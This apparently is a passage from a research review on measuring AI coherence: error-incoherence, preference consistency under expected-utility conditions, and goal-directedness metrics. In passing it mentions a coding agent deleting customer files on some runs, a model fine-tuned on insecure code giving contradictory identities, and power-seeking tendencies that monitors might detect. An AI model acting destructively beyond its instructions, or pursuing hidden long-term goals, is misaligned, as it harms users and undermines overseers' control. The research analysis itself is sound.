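Averaging a model's answers to the same question reduces variance, and the team confirmed this with o4-mini. They collected 320 answers to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. In the Brier version, variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same.

For the model that was right 90% of the time, averaging nine attempts would cut the variance from 0.18 to 0.02. The squared bias would stay at 0.02, so its error-incoherence would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. A developer could therefore make a system's errors look more systematic without changing the model. Averaging suits questions with a checkable answer but not most actions in the world, since an agent that has deleted a database can't return to the earlier state and make eight more attempts.

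### Rocks, tiny errors and games of chance

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* and the discussion below it raise several objections to the measure itself. One is that a rock would count as perfectly coherent because it does the same thing every time. A commenter replies that the paper is about highly capable systems, and that a rock may well be more coherent than the wind. This reply addresses the rock but not the broken model that the critic also mentions. A model that answers C to every question on a test scores 0 on the measure, the same as a capable model that makes the same few mistakes every time.

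At the other extreme, a nearly perfect model can have a very high error-incoherence score. The critic imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Variance makes up at least 99.9% of its error, but the model hardly ever fails, so it is strange to call it a hot mess. Hägele and colleagues say they deliberately chose a ratio because they wanted to know what errors look like, not how often they happen. That is a legitimate question, but error-incoherence is informative only alongside the total error. On a test of two-option questions, an error-incoherence of 0.9, calculated from Brier scores, could describe a model that fails once in ten attempts on every question, or one that fails once in ten attempts on a single question in a thousand and always gets the rest right.

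Another commenter points out that acting unpredictably is sometimes the best policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a strong opponent is to choose at random, so a perfect player would show a lot of variance. The same commenter regards a lack of variety as a serious fault in a model that helps with creative writing. This is a good reason not to apply the measure to games, negotiation or fiction, but it doesn't undermine the results on GPQA, where each question has one right answer, or on SWE-bench, where each test either passes or fails.

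Even when a question isn't a game, answers can also vary for reasons other than incoherence. Graham and colleagues point out that a question may be ambiguous, so that a model reads it differently on different attempts, or that the model may have no preference between the options but have to pick one. These explanations apply best to the safety questions. In an example that Hägele and colleagues picked because its variance was among the highest, Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every attempt when asked about being disconnected. The model may have had conflicting dispositions or no settled view to express.

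To exclude such cases, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that either had high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times. Another AI model then sorted the answers into groups, keeping two answers apart only if nobody could sincerely hold both. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls into group $k$, the spread is

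$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of positions. When 19 answers agree and one contradicts them, that number is about 1.2.

The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team trained further on insecure code averaged about 2.4. When asked 20 times to describe itself, this version gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time. So the method can detect a model that contradicts itself badly. The low scores of the ordinary models don't prove they are coherent, because the team chose questions on which contradictions would be hard to excuse, and developers often train models to answer questions like these consistently.

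Error-incoherence also combines failures that have different causes. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's files on some runs and not on others. It may have lost track of an instruction it read hours earlier, it may not have checked which folder it was in, or it may have weighed the instruction against finishing the job and decided differently each time. All three produce variance, but they need different remedies. Repeating the instruction just before the deletion might help if the agent had lost track of it, but not if the agent had considered it and made a bad decision. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study the mechanisms behind the variance. Testing whether a repeated instruction reduces it could begin to separate them.

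### A narrower name

Hägele and colleagues originally called their measure "incoherence", and their conference abstract still uses that name. One commenter compared this to a mistake that the 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* warned about, in which researchers build something technical, name it after a familiar human quality, run experiments on it, and then announce discoveries about the human quality. To justify the name, researchers would have to show that what they built resembles the human quality in the ways that matter.

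One of the paper's researchers, who admitted that the word had caused confusion, proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise description in the discussion of the critique. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for AI alignment. The revised paper calls the measure "error-incoherence".

The new name is better because it makes clear that the measure concerns errors, but it hasn't fully replaced the old one. The revised abstract still says that failures become "more incoherent" with longer reasoning. A reader who skips the definition could easily think this means the models' goals become less consistent, which the experiments didn't measure.

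### Systematic failures and random ones

Other studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether models repeat their mistakes. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three fairly small models on school mathematics problems that the models almost always solve. The team generated about 100,000 versions of each problem by changing the names and numbers, and looked at which versions caused the rare failures.

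The failures clustered around particular values. In one problem, someone juggles 168 balls, half of them golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made about 82% of its errors on this problem when the fraction was 2/7. It correctly worked out that there were 84 golf balls but then calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In the most striking examples from the other two models, a single value accounted for 81% and 86% of the errors. Taking a majority vote over more attempts made the errors cluster more, because voting removes occasional slips and leaves the mistakes a model usually makes.

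*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) reports something similar for models that interpret images. Six models tried three times per image to follow paths through it and give a sequence of eight colours. They tended to fail on the same images each time. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. There are so many possible sequences that this could hardly happen by chance.

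In *Capable but Unreliable*, Wilson Lee (2026) emphasises variation between runs instead. He analysed 22 models' attempts at 108 office and programming tasks, which each model tried three times using tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and databases. In 22.5% of model-task combinations, the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. Lee compared the tools used in these runs with the set that most successful runs had used. Failed runs looked no different from successful ones through the first half of the task, then drifted away from that set. After one unusual tool call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. This is the kind of accumulating error that Hägele and colleagues suspected, though Lee's claim that the drift causes the failures depends on assumptions about how random the runs are.

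In his data, the model also failed all three times in 65% of combinations, and these account for about 85% of all failed runs. Scoring each run as a pass or a fail gives an error-incoherence of only about 0.1, so by that measure most of the error is bias. But a model that fails a task three times may have failed in three different ways, and pass/fail scores don't record how it failed.

The findings are compatible because Kim and colleagues study which inputs a model fails on, while Lee studies what changes between runs on the same input. A model could make nearly all of its errors on problems with the fraction 2/7 and still solve some of those problems on a second attempt.

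Whether a failure counts as bias or variance also depends on what the researcher treats as the same task. Suppose a test uses 50 different fractions equally often in the juggling problem, and a model always gets it wrong when the fraction is 2/7 and never otherwise. If each fraction is a separate question, all of the error is bias and the error-incoherence is 0. If the juggling problem is one task and the fractions are random variation, the model passes 98% of the time and its error-incoherence is 0.98, although it has made the same mistakes.

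## Can coherence be measured by whether choices fit together?

A model can make the same choices every time and still be incoherent, if those choices are circular like the ones in Grace's fruit example. Measuring error-incoherence can't reveal this, because it requires a right answer to compare with, and there is no right answer to whether a kayak is better than a parrot. Preference coherence can be measured without right answers, because it depends only on how a system's choices relate to one another.

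Two teams have tested language models for coherence on much the same material. One concluded in 2025 that coherence increases as models become more capable, but the other concluded in June 2026 that it doesn't.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions that preferences must meet to fit a utility function when outcomes are uncertain. These conditions apply to preferences between *lotteries*, which give each possible outcome a probability.

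| Condition | What it requires | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, you prefer one or are indifferent | You can't compare a career in law with one in music, and a small pay rise for either doesn't settle it |
| Transitivity | If you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, you prefer X to Z | You prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea |
| Continuity | If you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y | You prefer $10 to $5 and $5 to death, but refuse any risk of death, however tiny, for the extra $5 |
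| Independence | Mixing the same third option into X and Y doesn't change which you prefer | You prefer Rome to Paris, but prefer a 50% chance of Paris to a 50% chance of Rome |

If preferences meet all four conditions, some utility function always gives the preferred lottery the higher expected utility. A system that breaks any of these conditions isn't maximising the expected value of any utility function.

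People break them too, and they do so systematically, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes in summarising the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In one well-known pattern, people take $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If $u(0)=0$, these choices imply

$$u(3000)>0.8\,u(4000)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.25\,u(3000)<0.2\,u(4000)$$

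Multiplying the second inequality by four gives the opposite of the first, so no utility function fits both.

Violations of transitivity are the easiest to count. A researcher takes many sets of three options and records how often the choices form a cycle. If a model chose at random between the options in every pair, a quarter of the sets would form cycles on average, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cycles. For independence, the researcher can ask pairs of questions like the ones above and count reversals. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that continuity places no restriction on choices among a finite collection of options. Someone who refuses a one-in-a-million risk of death might still accept one in a billion, so a questionnaire can only test a stronger condition in its place.

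*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on all four conditions and calculated the share of each model's decisions that complied. Models complied more often when they reasoned before answering, and often failed even basic requirements when they didn't.

The team then studied a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. When it chose between a sure payment and a gamble, it switched almost completely to the gamble once the gamble's average payout exceeded the payment. This is very coherent, but it may only show that the model treated the choice as an arithmetic exercise.

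### Fitting utilities to 500 outcomes

Questions are harder to treat as arithmetic when nobody can put a price on the outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of 500 outcomes, including "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and told them to respond with only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

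The list makes 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so an algorithm chose the pairs likely to be most informative. It favoured pairs whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons so far and had similar estimated utilities.

Because models don't always give the same answer, the team didn't look for a single number per outcome. They used a *Thurstonian* model, in which each outcome $o$ has an average utility $\mu(o)$ and a noise term with standard deviation $\sigma(o)$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

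$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi(d),\qquad d=\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma(x)^2+\sigma(y)^2}}$$

$d$ is the gap between the two average utilities, measured in standard deviations of the combined noise, and $\Phi$ converts it into a probability. If a kayak has an average utility of 1, a parrot has 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak 92% of the time. If both standard deviations were 2, it would choose the kayak only 64% of the time.

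A computer finds the averages and standard deviations that best fit the observed choices. The team then checked how well these predicted choices that the computer hadn't used. They compared this score and several others with each model's result on MMLU, the general-knowledge test:

| Property | What the team calculated | Trend with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Average confidence of the choices | Rises |
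| Transitivity | Probability of a cycle among three random outcomes | Falls below 1% in the largest models |
| Fit to a utility function | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Rises |
| Expected utility | Gap between a lottery's utility and the average utility of its outcomes | Shrinks |
| Utility maximisation | How often a free-text answer names the option with the highest utility | Rises above 60% in the largest models |

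The expected-utility result is the most impressive because it also held for lotteries whose probabilities the models had to work out themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning. For lotteries of this kind, models with higher MMLU scores tended to have a smaller gap between the utility of a lottery and the expected utility of its outcomes, with a correlation of about -0.68.

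Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models develop coherent value systems as they grow. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that the good fit, at least, holds in newer models. It repeated the procedure with seven models on outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic.

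The first three scores in the table are less independent than they look. Confidence is a poor measure of completeness, because someone who is indifferent between two options still has complete preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) instead measures completeness by how little probability a model puts on answers other than the options offered. A model that gives A and B a probability of 50% each is perfectly complete by this measure and as incomplete as possible by the confidence measure.

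More confident choices also produce fewer cycles, even if the underlying ranking stays the same. Suppose a model usually ranks three outcomes in the order X, Y, Z. If it follows that order 60% of the time in each pair, its sampled choices form a cycle 24% of the time. At 95%, they form a cycle less than 5% of the time. Confident choices are also easier to predict, so greater decisiveness alone could improve all three scores.

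Some of the rise in coherence could also come from larger models understanding the questions better, rather than from their having more settled values. The smallest model on the team's list had half a billion parameters and may have had trouble following the options.

### Improving an option step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) thought fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices was too easy a test of coherence, so in *Incoherent Values?* they asked whether a model's preferences extend to new cases. For example, a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

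Suppose a model prefers a new public library ($A$) to the discovery of a new species ($B$) 60% of the time. It prefers the same library with a better collection ($A^+$) to $A$ 95% of the time, but prefers $A^+$ to $B$ only 45% of the time. The first two results require $u(A^+)>u(A)>u(B)$, while the third requires $u(B)>u(A^+)$, so no utility function fits all three results.

Randomness can't explain this. If the model drew a new ranking of the three outcomes for every question, A-plus would be above A in 95% of the rankings and A above B in 60%. Both would be true in at least 55% of the rankings, and A-plus would be above B in all of those. The model should then choose A-plus over B at least 55% of the time, but it did so only 45% of the time.

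To test this on a large scale, the team had Claude Opus 4.6 turn suitable outcomes from the earlier study into seven-step ladders, each with the original outcome in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. After some manual corrections, they used GPT-5.5 to check 146 ladders and kept 100.

They compared every step with the same 30 statements, asking each question 20 times, ten in each order. This gave each model 3,000 curves, each showing how often a ladder's seven steps beat one of the statements. The main score, *strict monotonicity*, is the share of curves on which the win rate never falls as the outcome improves:

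$$p_1\le p_2\le\cdots\le p_7$$

The team tested 16 configurations of models, counting a model with reasoning on and off as two. The average score was 59.5%. These are the six models they tested both ways:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
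| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning seems to matter more than scale. Results from the GPT-5.4 family strongly support this. The smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it, and the middle model beat the largest both with and without reasoning. But reasoning made little difference to Nemotron and Opus, and it lowered GLM's score by almost nine points.

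The evidence on scale also comes mostly from this one family. The paper acknowledges that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, makes the effect of scale hard to isolate. It suggests that distillation might make the smaller models more coherent.

A strict score of 60% also sounds worse than it is, because a single dip anywhere on a curve counts as failure. If each of the six steps up a ladder had an independent 92% chance of not lowering the win rate, about 61% of curves would pass. Some dips are compatible with the random rankings described above. For example, if A-plus had beaten B 57% of the time, the curve would still have failed because A beat B 60% of the time, but 57% is above the 55% minimum.

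The score is too generous in other cases, because a model can do well with flat curves. A model that always answered "A" would produce a win rate of exactly half at every step and get a perfect score. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and unusually flat curves, and with reasoning on, only 58% of them showed a statistically reliable upward trend. A flat curve may be sensible, since no improvement to a library should make it better than saving a million lives. But it reveals little about whether the model noticed the improvement. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning scored only 25.3%, yet 86% of its curves showed an upward trend.

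Badly written ladders could also explain some failures. One of the three checks tested for unintended changes between steps. Of the 146 ladders, only 9 clearly passed this check, 22 clearly failed, and 115 were inconclusive. The team kept the inconclusive ones unless they failed another check. However, when the tested models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. So the models usually recognised the improvements, and many of the failures contradict their own preferences.

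The breakdown by topic is weaker evidence because the final set contained only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species. Scores were low for religion and personal freedom and high for life and species, and the authors suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Three outcomes picked at random from a list that includes kayaks and asteroid impacts usually differ a lot, so a model needs only a rough ranking to avoid cycles. The ladders test much finer distinctions. A model could rank broad classes of outcomes reliably and still judge small improvements inconsistently, just as a person can be sure they prefer health to money but be inconsistent about how much a slightly better kitchen is worth.

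### Scoring models by their contradictions

Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposed in 2026 that researchers take such tests directly from *representation theorems*, which, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, prove that behaviour meets certain conditions if and only if some objective explains it. He chose theorems that work with a finite number of answers. A researcher can then generate choice problems automatically, give them to a model, and calculate how far its answers are from meeting the conditions, without knowing the right answer to any problem. If the model passes, no other test of the same answers could show that they violate that standard of rationality.

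His first penalty applies to beliefs. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 60% and no rain 50%. If it bets at those odds, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. It spends $1.10 and gets back $1 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is a *Dutch book*, and the penalty is the largest guaranteed loss when the stakes add up to 1. Here the guaranteed loss is largest with half the stake on each ticket, so the penalty is 0.05.

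The second penalty applies to spending. Say apples cost $2 and pears $1, and a model with $10 buys four apples and two pears. The next day the prices are swapped, and it buys two apples and four pears. Each day it turned down the other day's basket, which would have cost only $8, so its choices contradict each other. To remove the contradiction, a researcher would have to ignore every alternative that cost at least 80% of the budget, so the penalty is $1-0.8=0.2$.

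The third penalty tests beliefs and preferences together by checking whether one set of probabilities and one utility function can explain how a model divides money between bets on different events. The test uses only the bets to estimate both, so a model could still pass if it bet consistently on probabilities other than the ones it stated. Andrews found no earlier study that ran such a test on language models.

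A good score means little if the test is easy. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 made budget choices and scored above 0.997 on average, where 1 is perfect, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. But the choices involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, so the model had few chances to contradict itself. Andrews suggests using richer problems, perhaps with a second model searching for inconsistencies. He would also count it as a violation when a model changes its answer because the wording changed.

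The result also depends on which conditions the researcher considers rational. In the tests by Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to a gamble with unknown odds. Under expected-utility theory, a systematic preference of this kind is a mistake, but weaker theories permit it, and Andrews notes that some people might want it in a system that faces real uncertainty.

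Andrews also wants developers to be able to use the penalties in training, but he warns that a perfectly coherent model could still have terrible goals, so the penalties can't replace other training signals. Using them in training would also change what a high score means. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers already train models to behave consistently across prompts that differ only in an irrelevant cue. A future model's high score after such training won't show that coherence comes from intelligence.

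### Does forced choice create the preferences?

A model that must answer "A" or "B" has no option for indifference between the two outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found that even leading models sometimes picked the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. In these cases, GPT-4o tended to pick A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet B.

The team interprets this as the models expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50-50 split, and the fitted utilities then predicted the other choices much better. But averaging would also cancel out a meaningless habit of picking the first letter, so the improvement doesn't show that the models were expressing indifference.

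A 50-50 split also doesn't show whether someone is indifferent between two options or unable to compare them. If you are exactly indifferent between a kayak and a parrot, you should prefer the kayak plus $10 to the parrot. If you can't compare them, your preferences are incomplete, and the $10 may make no difference. Researchers could use short ladders to look for this, and offer "no preference" as a third answer to see how many of the fitted preferences remain.

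A model's forced choices can also imply preferences that its direct answers contradict. From GPT-4o's choices, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. They note that the same model may deny favouring one country's people when asked directly. They treat the calculated value as a hidden bias, but it comes from curves fitted to many separate answers, and the model may never have compared those numbers of lives directly. Even if the value isn't a hidden bias, the two kinds of answer don't fit together, and a test that uses only forced choices won't count that as incoherence.

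The preferences may also belong to a role rather than to the model, since a single model can produce very different rankings in different roles. Mazeika and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to simulate politicians. The utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those it gave as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those it gave as Donald Trump. Prompting a mood can also change a model's choices. When Tak and colleagues prompted models to feel mild fear, the models never gambled.

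Without such instructions, the rankings seem fairly stable. Those of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little when the team translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions inside long software logs. So forced choice doesn't just produce noise. But testing consistency within one fixed role, as Andrews recommends, won't show whether the preferences would persist in a different role.

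### Do stated choices predict actions?

Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing behaviour by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is a good result when there are many options, but the models were still only saying what they would do in an imagined situation.

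*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models preferred technical jobs to real estate, explaining concepts to giving relationship advice, and well-written prompts to poor ones. They also preferred tasks that resembled what they write when left to write freely, which the paper calls "leisure". More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. This supports the 2025 finding with better evidence, because each choice determined what the model did next, though the models were still forced to choose.

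Preferences can also affect behaviour when nobody asks for a choice. *Value Leakage* (2026) gave models a task that earned money for charity and found that how long they persisted depended on who would receive the donation.

However, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the study that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, then used the same rankings in behavioural experiments. It found that a model's choices between outcomes can closely fit a utility function without those outcomes motivating it to act.

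*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models' answers in standard preference tests with their choices in strategic games. In the tests, all three gave roughly equal weight to their own payoff and their partner's. In the games, they gave less weight to the partner's payoff and to the environment. Each set of choices might fit a utility function on its own, so a model could score well for coherence in both settings even if its preferences appeared to differ between them.

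## How can goal-directedness be measured?

Measures of goal-directedness are about what a system does, because a model can rank 500 outcomes consistently without working towards any of them. Most of these measures build on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that it makes sense to ascribe a goal to a system if doing so helps you predict its behaviour.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws predict that a falling stone will follow a parabola, which you couldn't work out by assuming that the stone wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it turns on the heat when the room is cold" and "it tries to keep the room warm" are about equally simple and lead to the same predictions. Assuming a goal is much more useful for a game-playing computer. A full mechanical description of the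 neural network that picks moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, would be a huge list of numbers, but you can predict a lot about AlphaGo's play without those numbers by assuming that it is trying to win.

To turn this idea into a number, a researcher has to work out what behaviour a goal predicts and choose what to compare that prediction with. The formal measures differ mainly in the comparison they use.

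### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare two explanations of the same behaviour. The *device* explanation is a rule that links what the system perceives to what it does. The *agent* explanation is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. Each explanation starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule updates it:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{device})}$$

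Suppose the agent and device explanations are equally likely before any behaviour is observed. If the observed behaviour has a probability of 1% under the agent explanation and 0.1% under the device explanation, the probability that the system is an agent is about 91%.

The team tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to its own last move and to whatever is in the square in front of it, which still allows more than 100 trillion different rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes a wrong move. The calculation averages over all the rules on one side, and over all the goals and error rates on the other. The researchers chose the triangle's moves themselves and calculated how badly each explanation fitted, using minus the natural logarithm of the probability (lower is better):

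| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

These results mostly match intuition, but the probability that something is an agent doesn't measure how goal-directed it is. The odds that the triangle was an agent were about 940 to 1 when it went straight to a balloon, and about 98,000 to 1 when it wandered there in nearly twice the necessary time. The wandering triangle pursued its goal less efficiently, but its longer path gave an observer more evidence that it had a goal.

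The method also can't show when both explanations are bad. It gave a 92% probability that the randomly moving triangle was a device, although giving each of the four moves a 25% chance would have scored 138.6, better than either explanation. The triangle that appeared to change its mind counted as an agent only because the team allowed agents to switch goals in that case. With a single fixed goal, the agent explanation scored 92.1, worse than the device explanation. The result therefore depends partly on which goals and rules the observer thought to include.

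The problem remains even in an idealised version where the observer considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight, as in universal intelligence. A program that plans is still a program, so every agent is also a device. Describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of one general planning program, which limits how strongly the evidence can ever favour the agent explanation. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. This could count so heavily against devices that plan that almost everything would look like an agent, so they would then penalise agents too. It isn't obvious how large that second penalty should be.

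### Policies that suit many rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways in which a policy could have arisen. You could pick it at random from all possible policies. Or you could make up a random reward function, which assigns a reward to each step the system might take, and choose a policy that is best or nearly best for that reward. The goal-directedness of a policy $\pi$ is the ratio of its probabilities:

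$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{chosen for a random reward})}{P(\pi\mid\text{picked at random})}$$

A system with four actions in each of ten situations has $4^{10}$ (about a million) possible policies. If choosing by reward produces a particular policy once in 10,000 tries, its score is about 105, because choosing uniformly at random would produce it only once in $4^{10}$ tries. A policy scores highly if it suits many different rewards.

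There are too many reward functions to check each one, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two sources. If the classifier estimates that a policy came from the reward-based source with probability $p$, Bayes' rule gives $G=p/(1-p)$. For example, an estimate of 0.5 gives a score of 1, and 0.9 gives a score of 9.

This doesn't exclude contrived goals, since some reward function will reward a system for doing exactly what it already does. A stricter version therefore uses *sparse* rewards, which are zero for all but a few steps. A system that does well with sparse rewards usually has to plan several moves ahead because it gets no reward on the way.

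Xu and Rivera tested the measure on 10,000 small random environments, each with ten situations and four actions. The best clue that a policy had been chosen to earn a reward was that it seldom stayed in the same place. Policies with high scores also kept more situations within reach. Earlier theoretical work had linked such behaviour to power-seeking, so the measure detects something relevant to the risk argument, at least in these small environments.

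Their test on a language model is much less convincing. They fine-tuned copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each text, as is normal, while others learned from only one random token per text, as a stand-in for sparse reward. A classifier that read the models' internal activity could distinguish the two groups, even when the copies had trained on a different set of problems. It placed copies that had learned from ten tokens per text between the two groups. But a random token in the solution to a maths problem is hardly a distant goal, so the classifier may have detected only how the researchers trained each copy, and nothing about what the copy pursues.

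### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does.

Their example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. The proposed goal is a utility function $u$ that gives 1 for getting the cheese and -1 for missing it. The computation has three steps:

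1. For every average utility the mouse could achieve, find the policy that achieves exactly that much and is otherwise as random as possible. (*Entropy* is a measure of randomness.) This gives a model of a cheese-seeking mouse at every level of skill, with no further assumptions about how it behaves.
2. Choose the model that best predicts what the mouse does.
3. Calculate how much better it predicts than a guess that gives every action the same probability.

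For a single choice, the models from the first step all have the form

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta u(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta u(s,a')}}$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a$ is an action, and $\beta$ says how strongly the goal influences the choice. At 0 the mouse moves at random. As $\beta$ grows it almost always goes for the cheese, and a negative $\beta$ makes it more likely to go the other way. If the system has $n$ actions to choose from at each decision, then

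$$\text{MEG}_u(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{\text{decisions}}\Big(\log_2\pi_\beta(a\mid s)-\log_2\frac{1}{n}\Big)\Big]$$

When there are several decisions in a row, a value that includes expected later rewards replaces $u$ in the first formula.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model has $\beta=\ln 2\approx0.69$, because it then predicts a move towards the cheese with probability $2/(2+0.5)=0.8$. The score is

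$$0.8\log_2 0.8+0.2\log_2 0.2+1\approx0.28\text{ bits}$$

The paper uses natural logarithms and gets 0.19, which is the same amount in different units. Other mice score as follows:

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| Always | 1 bit |
| 80% of the time | 0.28 bits |
| Half the time, at random | 0 bits |
| 20% of the time | 0.28 bits |
| Never | 1 bit |

MEG is unsigned, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always gets it. This makes sense if you want to know whether the outcome is an accident, since always avoiding the cheese would be as strange a coincidence as always finding it. MacDermott and colleagues note that researchers who find this odd could give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance.

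A mouse that always turns left scores 0 on MEG because, although it is perfectly predictable, knowing about the cheese doesn't help you predict it. MEG therefore avoids a problem with error-incoherence. Under that measure, a model that answers C to every question looks perfectly coherent.

MEG can also grow with the number of decisions. A mouse that makes ten separate choices of this kind and gets 80% of them right scores 2.8 bits, more than a perfect mouse that makes only one. Like the odds in the balloon experiment, MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, so comparing scores from tasks of different lengths is misleading.

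### When nobody knows the goal

Researchers often don't know what a system is aiming for. They can then calculate MEG for every utility function in some set $\mathcal{U}$ and take the highest score:

$$\text{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi)=\max_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\text{MEG}_u(\pi)$$

MacDermott and colleagues define the set of possible goals by choosing which features of the world a goal may depend on. If it may depend only on the cheese, the mouse that always turns left still scores 0. If it may depend on where the mouse ends up, "be on the left" predicts every move and the score rises to 1 bit. If it may depend on the actions themselves, every system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, because its goal could be to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes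 would reveal little.

In practice, a neural network represents the utility function, and a computer adjusts the network and $\beta$ together to improve the predictions. This search may miss the utility function that predicts best, so the result is only a lower bound on goal-directedness.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards something its actions don't affect. In another theorem, they show that if a system's actions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. People monitoring an AI system could therefore find evidence of a long-term goal before its long-term effects occur.

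The team's experiments use a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which a simulated agent has to get from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff along the top edge. In 30% of moves, wind pushes it one square closer to the cliff. The researchers varied the size of the goal and measured the best policy for each size. The scores are in natural-logarithm units, each worth about 1.44 bits:

| Squares that count as the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for an unknown goal |
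|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

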